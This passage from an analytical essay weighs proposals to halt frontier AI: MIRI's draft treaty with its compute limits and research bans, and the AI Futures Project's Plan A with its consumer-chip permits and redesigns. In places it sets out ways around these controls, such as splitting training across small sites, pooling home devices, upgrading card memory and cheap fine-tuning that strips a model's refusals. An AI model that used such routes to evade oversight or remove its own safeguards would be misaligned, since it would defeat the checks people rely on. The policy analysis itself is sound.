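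Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as the warning sign, and calls for a response if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s on current trends. Better training methods could have the same effect much sooner. If they become three times as efficient each year, the number of devices needed halves in less than eight months, and even at 1.5 times a year it halves in about 20 months.

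## Whether one home computer could ever train or run a dangerous AI

Any forecast of when a falling limit reaches home computers depends on the compute needed for a given ability continuing to shrink, which it can't do forever. If it fell threefold every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would shrink to a single arithmetic step in about fifty years. The requirement has to level off somewhere, and nobody knows whether that point is above or below the just under 4 × 10^21 FLOP that a fairly fast home computer can do in a year.

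### The case that it could fall that far

The main reason to expect a low floor is that human brains learn from far less material than language models do. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion word fragments, roughly 150,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also learn by seeing and handling things, and evolution prepared their brains to learn. But whatever children inherit from evolution must fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte.

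In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match a brain, given the right software. His estimate from counting the signals between neurons ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations per second is almost exactly the speed of one H100, so a good gaming PC has about a third of it. Matching a person's learning would be much harder. A person of about thirty has lived for a billion seconds, which at that rate makes 10^24 FLOP, coincidentally the level of MIRI's ban. A home computer would need about 270 years to match this central estimate, or less than three years to match the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

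Yudkowsky thinks a computer could in principle be far more efficient than a brain, because biology is bad at computing. A nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to pass on a signal. This argument is mostly about wasted energy, and it doesn't show how few operations would be enough. He gives no minimum in his policy writing either. He and Soares would let a person own eight unmonitored H100s, which have roughly the computing power of 24 to 80 home computers, but they chose that limit with today's methods in mind.

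The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI as capable and as fast as a human will need something like one consumer gaming card, even for training from scratch.

Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple, since it fits in the genome and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

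Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that would take a home computer eight months, and it is only a quarter of the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring. The run would be legal even on the first day of the treaty, before anyone had lowered a limit, and regulators would neither supervise it nor know about it. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence.

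*Foom & Doom 1* does not defend the compute figure, which rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range implies a higher figure for thirty years of learning. For Byrnes to be right, the AI would have to learn from much less experience than a person gets, or the brain would have to do less arithmetic than Carlsmith thought.

Such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, though he can name a few late inventions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which supports his point that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved. But he also expected language models to be no more important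 to the search for a new method than earlier research tools, and that now looks doubtful. If they can do much of the searching, the method could be found sooner than he thought.

### The case for a higher floor

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* compares AI to video games. Programmers reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and no engineer, however clever, will make one run a modern game engine. Good programmers also reached the limits of each new generation of hardware fairly quickly.

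The analogy makes it plausible that a floor exists, but gives little indication of where it is. In chess, better software greatly reduced the computing power needed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke calculated that the modern program Stockfish would play as well on a 1994 home PC as IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997. Home computers were therefore fast enough for championship chess years before they had the software. However, Stockfish's developers had tuned it with millions of test games on much newer machines, so a 1994 PC could have run the program but probably couldn't have been used to develop it.

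Evidence from AI itself mostly favours a higher estimate of the minimum compute a dangerous AI would need. The largest measured gains in training efficiency depend on scale, so they shrink on small machines. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also says that it is historically rare for a radically better design to work with far less compute than the leading laboratories use. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard, although advances in neuroscience might make it easier.

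That argument is good for any one year, but weaker for a halt meant to last decades. Even a 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year would add up to about 26% over thirty years. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty has this weakness. They expect approaches other than deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI, to need far less compute, and they write that the agreement would not hold if one succeeded.

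Gradual improvement alone seems unlikely to let a single home computer train a dangerous AI from scratch. It is hard to rule out that a new method of the kind Byrnes describes could.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test this by fixing a budget that a home computer can manage, say 10^21 FLOP, and measuring every year how good a model they can train from scratch. They would have to exclude text written by larger models from the training data, or they would partly be measuring how well small models copy larger ones. If small models stopped improving while large ones continued, the floor would probably be high. Patel and Han ran a smaller version of this test at 10^19 FLOP and found slow but real progress.

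A model that learned from 100 million words what others learn from trillions would be much stronger evidence for Byrnes's view. So would a useful simulation of the cortex. He writes that there are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but that the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use.

Byrnes also predicts that language models will never found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about language models, but the brain would still be an example of something that learns from less data.

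Years without a breakthrough would be only limited evidence that none is coming. Byrnes thinks getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of work. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, the same step takes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, the world just before the breakthrough would look much like a world in which it never comes.

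### Training, retraining and running

Instead of training a dangerous model from scratch, the owner of a home computer can download an open-weight model and train it further or simply run it. A cap on training compute has much less effect on these uses.

Further training takes little compute because the original developer's training has already produced most of the model's ability. Training a model of 27 billion parameters on 100 million word fragments takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which a fast home computer can do in a day and a half. Memory used to be the obstacle, since ordinary training of such a model needs more than 400 gigabytes. Dettmers and colleagues (2023) reduced the memory needed with *QLoRA*, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains a small number of added parameters. They adapted a model of 33 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte consumer card in under twelve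 hours.

That is enough to remove a model's refusals or teach it a narrow skill. MIRI's separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP is aimed at far bigger efforts. One home computer would take about 27 years to perform that many operations.

No amount of inference counts towards a training cap. Scher and colleagues call the growing gains from inference an early sign that their reliance on training limits may not hold up.

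### What one consumer card could run in late 2026

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. The small models performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on an index of general ability, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

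Small models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting. In August its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on the firm's index. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that this was one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The best closed models had scored 57 by April.

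Small models look weaker on harder tests. By late November the firm had moved to a new version of the index, mostly long professional and scientific tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists a score of 20, well above the median of 11 for comparable models, and an average time of almost half an hour per task. Small models also do worse on factual knowledge. On a test that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes this to size, and thinks longer reasoning can't make up for it.

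These models fit on ordinary gaming hardware once users compress them. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 gigabytes when each parameter is cut to four bits, which typically lowers a model's score by one to three index points. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score available on a top-end MacBook rose from 10 to 47, although its maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, ran a model of 74 billion parameters at about 90 word fragments a second on an older card that sells second-hand for around $1,580.

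Claims that home computers can run much larger models need more care. *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (Axel Labs, 2026) describes a model running quickly with a single gaming card, but the machine also had a server processor and used 468 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and few people own such a machine. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that needs only 25 gigabytes of memory but runs slowly.

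The length of the lag depends on the test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, a model small enough for a gaming card scored 144 at its release in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page. The frontier had passed that score eleven months earlier, by Epoch AI's record of leading models. Open-weight models of any size trailed by an average of four months in Epoch AI's comparison from May 2026. In cyber abilities the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for.

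| Models compared with the closed frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on one RTX 5090, August 2025 | Four public measures | 6–12 months |
| Qwen 35B-A3B, February 2026 | Epoch AI's capabilities index | About 11 months |
| Open-weight, any size, May 2026 | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 4 months |
| Open-weight, any size, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight, any size | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

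A lag of six months to a year on public tests seems about right for a single consumer card in late 2026. If the lag grows as much on private tests for small models as it does for open models in general, it could be nearly twice as long on unfamiliar work.

### When running a model is the danger

MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict inference because it assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough to need controls. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that this would take "more invasive measures". The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research.

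Home computers might be able to run a dangerous AI years before any training limit reaches them. If the limit falls by a factor of three each year, the 10^24 ban would take about five years to reach a home computer, whereas models that run on a gaming card have recently caught up with the frontier in about a year.

A halt would slow this catch-up, because someone has to train each new small model. By the usual formula, training Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, because the model uses only about three billion of its parameters for each word. MIRI's draft would allow a run of that size under inspection. Training a model that used 27 billion parameters for every word would take nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same amount of text, well over the limit. Inspectors could block many of the small models that would bring frontier abilities to home users, but not those already downloaded.

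How much harm a single home copy could do depends on the kind of danger. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. One copy is enough to give that help, although small models may be less useful because they have poor factual knowledge. Automating AI research probably takes many copies working together, which is easier in a data centre. On Byrnes's view, needing many copies is not much of a safeguard, because he expects the world to have enough chips already to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

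Scher and colleagues propose stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. People could then keep running whatever they had already downloaded, and governments would have no reason to monitor what home computers run.

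## MIRI's answer: stop the research that makes training cheaper

Stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model works only while training one takes more compute than the limit allows, and every improvement in methods reduces the compute needed. A coalition could keep lowering the limit until it covered home computers, but Scher and colleagues reject this. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that trying to is "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it would work. If the coalition instead left the limit unchanged, models trained under it would become more capable. The remaining option is to stop methods from improving, so their draft treaty restricts research as well as computation.

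They give no argument for the moral judgement, but their enforcement plan is consistent with it. An appendix to the draft sets a timetable for registering chips, with clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 in year two. The timetable lists "Never" for a single H100, which is three to ten times as fast as a home computer.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but their case for it is mainly that a halt requires it. AI becomes more capable through both extra compute and better algorithms, so if a government limits only one, AI can still improve through the other. Someone who doesn't want to prevent superintelligence has no reason to accept that research should be restricted.

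Lowering the limit on a schedule would also fail to catch a sudden jump in efficiency or a new approach that needed very little compute. Even a government willing to monitor home computers would therefore have some reason to restrict research.

### What the draft forbids

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
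- decentralised training, and training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The ban on decentralised training protects the rule that large clusters must register. MIRI reports in a summary of its 2026 research that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware, split among sites too small to require monitoring. Efficient chips also make a data centre easier to hide, because it draws less power.

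The coalition might add to the list research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, according to the notes to Article VIII, if such hardware made the treaty harder to verify. The notes also mention brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, in case either seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

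A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical agency would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help with it in other ways. Scher and colleagues made this list long to cover projects that cross borders, such as one in which a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third.

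The draft's whitelist of techniques approved for monitored runs extends the research ban to training above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI expects the list to consist of algorithms that existed before the treaty. If inspectors found a newer one, they could stop the run and would have evidence that somebody had broken the ban. Someone who secretly invented a better method therefore couldn't use it openly on a large registered cluster.

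The whitelist offers no protection below 10^22 FLOP, which would take a fairly fast home computer about 2.7 years. Protection against training at home therefore has to come from the ban on research alone.

### Who would enforce it

Under Article IX, every country would have a national agency enforce the ban. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of researchers.

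They think tracking is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. The announcements and papers for six leading AI models list 2,708 contributors in total. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may know the basics. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes that tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter.

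That paper lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at uncovering secret projects. His model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he prefers automated review of their code, which could report a violation to inspectors without showing them the rest of the code.

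Scher expects the law itself to deter most people. He informally estimates that the effort going into frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He thinks academics and others with few resources would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

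### The nuclear precedent

The draft's closest precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen with no access to government files works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The National Nuclear Security Administration decides case by case what the rule covers, and the Research Controls division would do the same for AI.

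Nobody knows whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues list several other precedents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions, and arms-export rules restricted encryption until 1996. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists, and a similar programme could employ AI researchers whose jobs the treaty abolished.

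They think these cases show that governments can adopt such measures but do not guarantee that the measures would work for AI. They credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, even one such failure would defeat the purpose of a halt.

Nuclear secrecy also has a physical backstop, because someone who learns to design a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Large clusters of chips serve the same purpose in MIRI's plan, but only while training a dangerous model requires one.

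### What slower progress would buy

Suppose the restrictions work imperfectly, and the compute needed for a given ability falls 1.2-fold a year instead of threefold. The home computer is the same as before, with 0.3 H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% utilisation, and it does not get faster. The 10^24 ban starts about 267 times above what this machine can do, so it would reach the machine after

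log 267 / log 1.2 ≈ 31 years

| Limit | Years to reach a home computer at 3× a year | At 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-chip cluster limit | 3.5–4.6 | 21–28 |
| 10^24 training ban | 5.1 | 31 |
| 10^23 post-training ban | 3.0 | 18 |
| 10^22 monitoring line | 0.9 | 5.4 |

If the limit fell 1.2-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take about six times as long to reach any given level. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. At the threefold rate, the limit would reach home computers long before such a halt ended, but at the slower rate it might not reach them in that time.

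Scher's estimate of the remaining research effort suggests that progress could be held to 1.2-fold a year, at least if people do the research. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. Because staff numbers have grown so fast, all past research amounts to only a little more than one year of work at the current level. Ten years at a tenth of the current effort would add one more such year. That would roughly double the total and make AI about twice as efficient, a gain of 7% a year. Progress of 1.2-fold a year over the same decade would take about half of the current effort.

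Faster home computers would offset much of the gain. If they keep improving by about 11% a year, as top gaming cards recently have, the 10^24 ban would arrive after a little over 19 years instead of 31. If the price of computing speed falls 30% a year, as Scott Alexander says it does, the ban would arrive after about 10 years. This is a good reason for the draft to restrict chip research too.

A single breakthrough would also bring the date forward by more if methods were otherwise improving slowly. A method that cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, the usual estimate for the transformer, would bring the date forward by 11 years if methods otherwise improved 1.2-fold a year, but by less than two years if they improved threefold a year.

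### Small experiments

Much useful research needs very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Half could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019).

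Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This strengthens MIRI's case for restricting research separately, but also shows how hard such a restriction would be to enforce. Eight H100s are half the number anyone could own without registering. Scher estimates the equivalent computation at about 10^21 FLOP, which a fairly fast home computer could do in about three months. He describes hardware on this scale as more than the average consumer owns but "small enough to be effectively undetectable".

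He replies that small experiments often mislead. Developers report that many ideas work in a small test and then fail in a large one, so a serious project eventually needs a big cluster, which monitors would be watching. The largest known gains also depend on scale. These points are reassuring about secret attempts to build a frontier model, but less reassuring about home computers after the limit has fallen a long way, because someone training a model on a small machine only needs a method that works on small machines.

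### Ideas that spread and rules that blur

A new method can also spread far beyond the person who found it, and nobody can recall it once it is published. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classes algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. The AI Futures Project's Plan A accepts that algorithms are hard to contain and would make AI research public instead, so that companies have less to gain from racing to discover new methods.

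Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". A field without conferences, journals, salaries or investors would move much more slowly, even if some determined people carried on in private.

Deciding which research to ban is a harder problem, because a better training algorithm invented for reading X-rays may also work for a general-purpose model. Scher leaves that decision to others and concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. He suggests that researchers in high-risk organisations register their plans so that reviewers can rule on doubtful cases before the work begins.

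Improvements in training data may be the hardest kind of progress for regulators to ban. Scher says they could be hard to detect and define. An agreement might limit the amount of machine-written text in the training data, or specify which models may produce it, but filtering ordinary web pages also helps. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data saved about three times as much compute as better recipes did, so it may also be the most useful kind of progress on a home computer.

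A rule broad enough to cover most of this work would also stop a lot of harmless research. Scher and colleagues hope to spare fields outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also admit that some progress may continue whatever governments do. Governments might therefore still have to lower the limit, though the research ban would let them do so more slowly.

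### When AI systems do the research

A plan based on tracking several thousand experts assumes that those experts, rather than AI, do the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. The assumption is less plausible now. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of this acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

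OpenAI has said it plans to build a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", as MIRI notes. In June 2026 Scher still considered people important to the research, but he expected AI systems to do much more of it within several years. He thought they would probably be doing a large share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty came into force.

Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective once AI can automate the research. If partial automation made each remaining researcher five times as productive, a tenth of the current research effort would achieve as much as half of it does now. In Tadepalli's model, that is enough for progress of 1.2-fold a year.

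Scher thinks automation makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, especially small models on consumer hardware. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring a person. Companies that run models for customers could also screen requests for forbidden research, as they already do for some other dangerous uses.

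Screening would not reach a model that someone downloaded and ran at home. Models that run on a single gaming card have stayed close behind the frontier, so models with the research skills of today's best could run on home computers within a year or two, unless a treaty blocked the training of new small models. But a model running on one card can't do much research at a time.

MIRI's answer is to start the halt before such models exist. Scher suggests banning the training of models that could automate restricted research. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of the training data and prohibit any model that scored too high on tests of AI research. He notes that no one can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The ban would also come too late for capable models that people had already downloaded, and there will be more of these the longer a halt is delayed.

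### Could society simply stop?

The reader of MIRI's essay who thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence wanted a plan that never had to enforce a limit so low. Research restrictions are partly meant to meet that standard by keeping the compute needed from falling that far. But governments would have to enforce them against people who can experiment on a few chips, which is also hard. The restrictions would do nothing if 10^20 FLOP were already enough with known methods.

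In another LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that a long halt need not end in total surveillance. If better algorithms threatened to make consumer hardware dangerous, society could choose not to do the research that would produce them, and it could also stop making faster chips. The participant thought this might put off the need for surveillance for more than a hundred years.

The arithmetic supports this only if both kinds of progress nearly stop. The 10^24 ban would take a century to reach a home computer only if methods and hardware together improved by less than 6% a year, and gaming cards alone have recently improved by 11%. Another participant expected that within 10 to 15 years people would be able to train models better than today's best on hardware too small to look like a data centre.

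Their disagreement was largely about where important discoveries come from. The optimist was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not make those discoveries soon. On this view, the authorities could leave most of computer science alone and step in when someone tried to publish something like a method that doubled training efficiency. Nuclear research was one comparison, but a critic pointed out that physicists can freely develop lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheap, and the authorities take an interest only when someone applies the lasers to enrichment. The critics also expected far more people to want to work independently on AI than on bombs.

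The evidence on past progress favours the optimist, because much of that progress came from rapidly growing staffs and budgets, and a ban could cut both. The evidence is much less relevant to a new method of the kind Steven Byrnes expects, which might come from a few people working on theory. Scher and colleagues accept that such a project might need only a few researchers and "commonly available hardware". An agency that tracked former AI company employees would have no particular reason to look for these researchers.

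## Capping or redesigning consumer chips

A few people with a better training method and ordinary hardware could evade a ban on research. Governments could also limit how much computing power the public can buy, or require home chips to be designed to be bad at training. They would enforce these rules at the factory, so nobody would have to inspect people's computers.

### Plan A's permits

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, includes both production caps and chip redesigns, but only as a fallback. The plan would let AI advance slowly towards superintelligence in about 2040, and most of its rules apply to data centres. Consumer devices matter because someone might secretly pool 5 to 10% of them to train a frontier model. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would step in if production seemed likely to reach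 about twice its current level. They could cap production with tradable permits, require chips that can't train AI, or cap ordinary chips while leaving redesigned ones unlimited.

With tradable permits, governments would limit how much consumer hardware manufacturers could make each year, and a firm that wanted to make more than its permits allowed would have to buy permits from another firm. Customers would not need a licence, but they would pay for the permits through higher computer prices, much like a tax.

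When the trigger is reached depends on whether regulators count devices or computing power. Alexander puts it in the mid-2030s, assuming that AI doesn't set off an economic explosion. That date implies growth of about 8% a year, which is plausible for the number of devices but low for their computing power. Between 2016 and 2025, Nvidia's top gaming cards got roughly 30% faster each year in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, although the latest generation improved by only about 11% a year. Even with flat sales, the computing power sold would double in about two and a half years at the 30% rate and in under seven at the 11% rate.

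The need for permits also depends on how fast the economy grows. In Plan A's scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. If production of consumer electronics grew at close to that rate, it would double in little more than a year, and permits would probably be necessary early in the plan.

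A production cap works only against pooling, because once a single computer can train a dangerous model, the number of others produced makes little difference. The cap also covers only new devices, whereas a pool could include every device still in use. If production stayed at twice today's level, the number of devices in use would eventually double, and the share of them needed to train today's frontier model would fall to between 2.5 and 5%, even without better training methods.

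### What a redesign could limit

A redesigned chip would have to be bad at training but still good at graphics and at running models. This is difficult because the arithmetic is so similar. To run a model, a chip multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of parameters W in each layer, giving the outputs Y = XW. Training includes that step and adds two more:

signal for the layer before = G × Wᵀ

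correction to the parameters = Xᵀ × G

Here G measures how much the model's error changes with each output, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. All three steps are matrix multiplications, so a chip that does the first quickly can do the others quickly too. Some of Alexander's readers made the same objection about graphics, which are also mostly linear algebra.

Training a model ordinarily takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while running one compressed to four bits takes half a byte. A 16-gigabyte card can just about run a model of 27 billion parameters but can train one of only about a billion. A cap on memory would therefore affect training far more than running, though it would also hurt video editors and stop people from running larger models at home. Owners could get around the cap by keeping most of a model in the computer's ordinary memory or by adding memory to the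 card. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank report from before GPT-5, cites news stories about Chinese workshops that upgrade the memory on gaming cards for AI work.

Fast links between chips are another possible target. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls them a key requirement for training the most advanced models. *Keep the Future Human* suggests giving each chip a built-in list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. Gamers would hardly notice, since games use one card and Nvidia dropped its fast link from gaming cards after the 30 series. People who run large models across several cards would lose more. But a computer training alone needs no links to other computers, and computers that share updates every few hours can do so over the internet. Epoch AI notes that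 many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind training in data centres.

Manufacturers could also restrict number formats. Training usually needs 16-bit numbers and even more precise sums, because it adds up many tiny corrections that coarser arithmetic would round away. A trained model runs well with eight bits or four. Nvidia's gaming cards already have a mild restriction: the RTX 5090 computes the more precise sums at half speed, while Nvidia's professional cards compute them at full speed. A larger penalty would slow training further without affecting most local models. However, developers have learned to train with less precision, as DeepSeek did with 8-bit numbers for V3. Games also need fast 32-bit arithmetic to place objects and light scenes.

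Removing the matrix units, the circuits built for matrix multiplication, would slow training surprisingly little. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090's ordinary graphics circuits do about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, half the card's rate with its matrix units at 16-bit training precision and a quarter of its rate with 8-bit numbers. Many recent games would run worse, because they use the matrix units to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Local models would run worse too.

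Suppose a redesign makes home computers r times slower at training, and the compute needed for a given ability falls g-fold a year. If the limit falls at the same rate, it reaches home computers log r / log g years later than it would have without the redesign.

| Cut in training speed | Delay at 3× a year | At 1.5× a year | At 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
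| 10× | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | 25.3 years |

A tenfold cut is worthwhile if research restrictions have already slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, but it gains only about two years at the historical rate of progress. A hundredfold cut in the speed of all of a card's arithmetic would return PC graphics to roughly their 2009 level.

Chipmakers have a commercial incentive to keep consumer and data-centre chips somewhat separate. IAPS pointed out that they want companies to buy the expensive data-centre models, and that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. It estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times faster than consumer chips at training large models in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. But it also warned that it is very hard to stop chip designers from gaming precise technical definitions,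 so it advised American export officials to keep relying, for now, on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres. That test can't identify a gaming card that is too good at training.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes inference-only hardware in a list of measures for a halt, along with tracking sales of consumer computing power. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop kits that would convert existing hardware to inference only, and says in its list of further work for *Plan A* that parts of this are in progress. The kits are part of the plan's scheme for data centres, where the task is easier because a large training run needs far more traffic between servers than answering customers' questions does. Restricting that traffic can prevent large training runs without stopping inference, but this method doesn't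 apply to a single home computer, which has no such traffic.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has gone much further by building a chip with one small language model's parameters fixed in its circuits. Such a chip couldn't train a new model from scratch, but it also couldn't run games or a different model. A home computer would therefore still need a graphics card, which could be used to train models.

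Under some proposals, the chip itself would enforce a limit. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes mechanisms that could measure training compute and block any run above a threshold unless the user had a licence. On a home computer, the chip would first have to distinguish training from everything else the owner does, which comes close to the monitoring a redesign is supposed to avoid.

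### The ban on new open-weight models

Inference-only chips would also not stop people from running a dangerous model they had downloaded. Plan A deals with this by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Governments would enforce the ban on the companies that train them, and nobody would search home computers for models people already had.

Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but suspects it may turn out to be small. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts companies would give models away if training one cost $10 billion in 2030. The argument is weaker for small models that fit on a gaming card. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and Qwen3-30B-A3B took less compute than that. Companies could easily afford to keep releasing models of that size, so the ban would probably matter to home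 users.

In return, Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, an AI policy researcher, who finds it misleading to present a plan as more open when it bans open weights and merely forces companies to publish algorithms. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

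Publishing training methods also works against limits on home hardware, because anyone could use those methods to train more efficiently. Plan A's regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, but they would not stop algorithms from improving or spreading.

### Freezing or dismantling chip production

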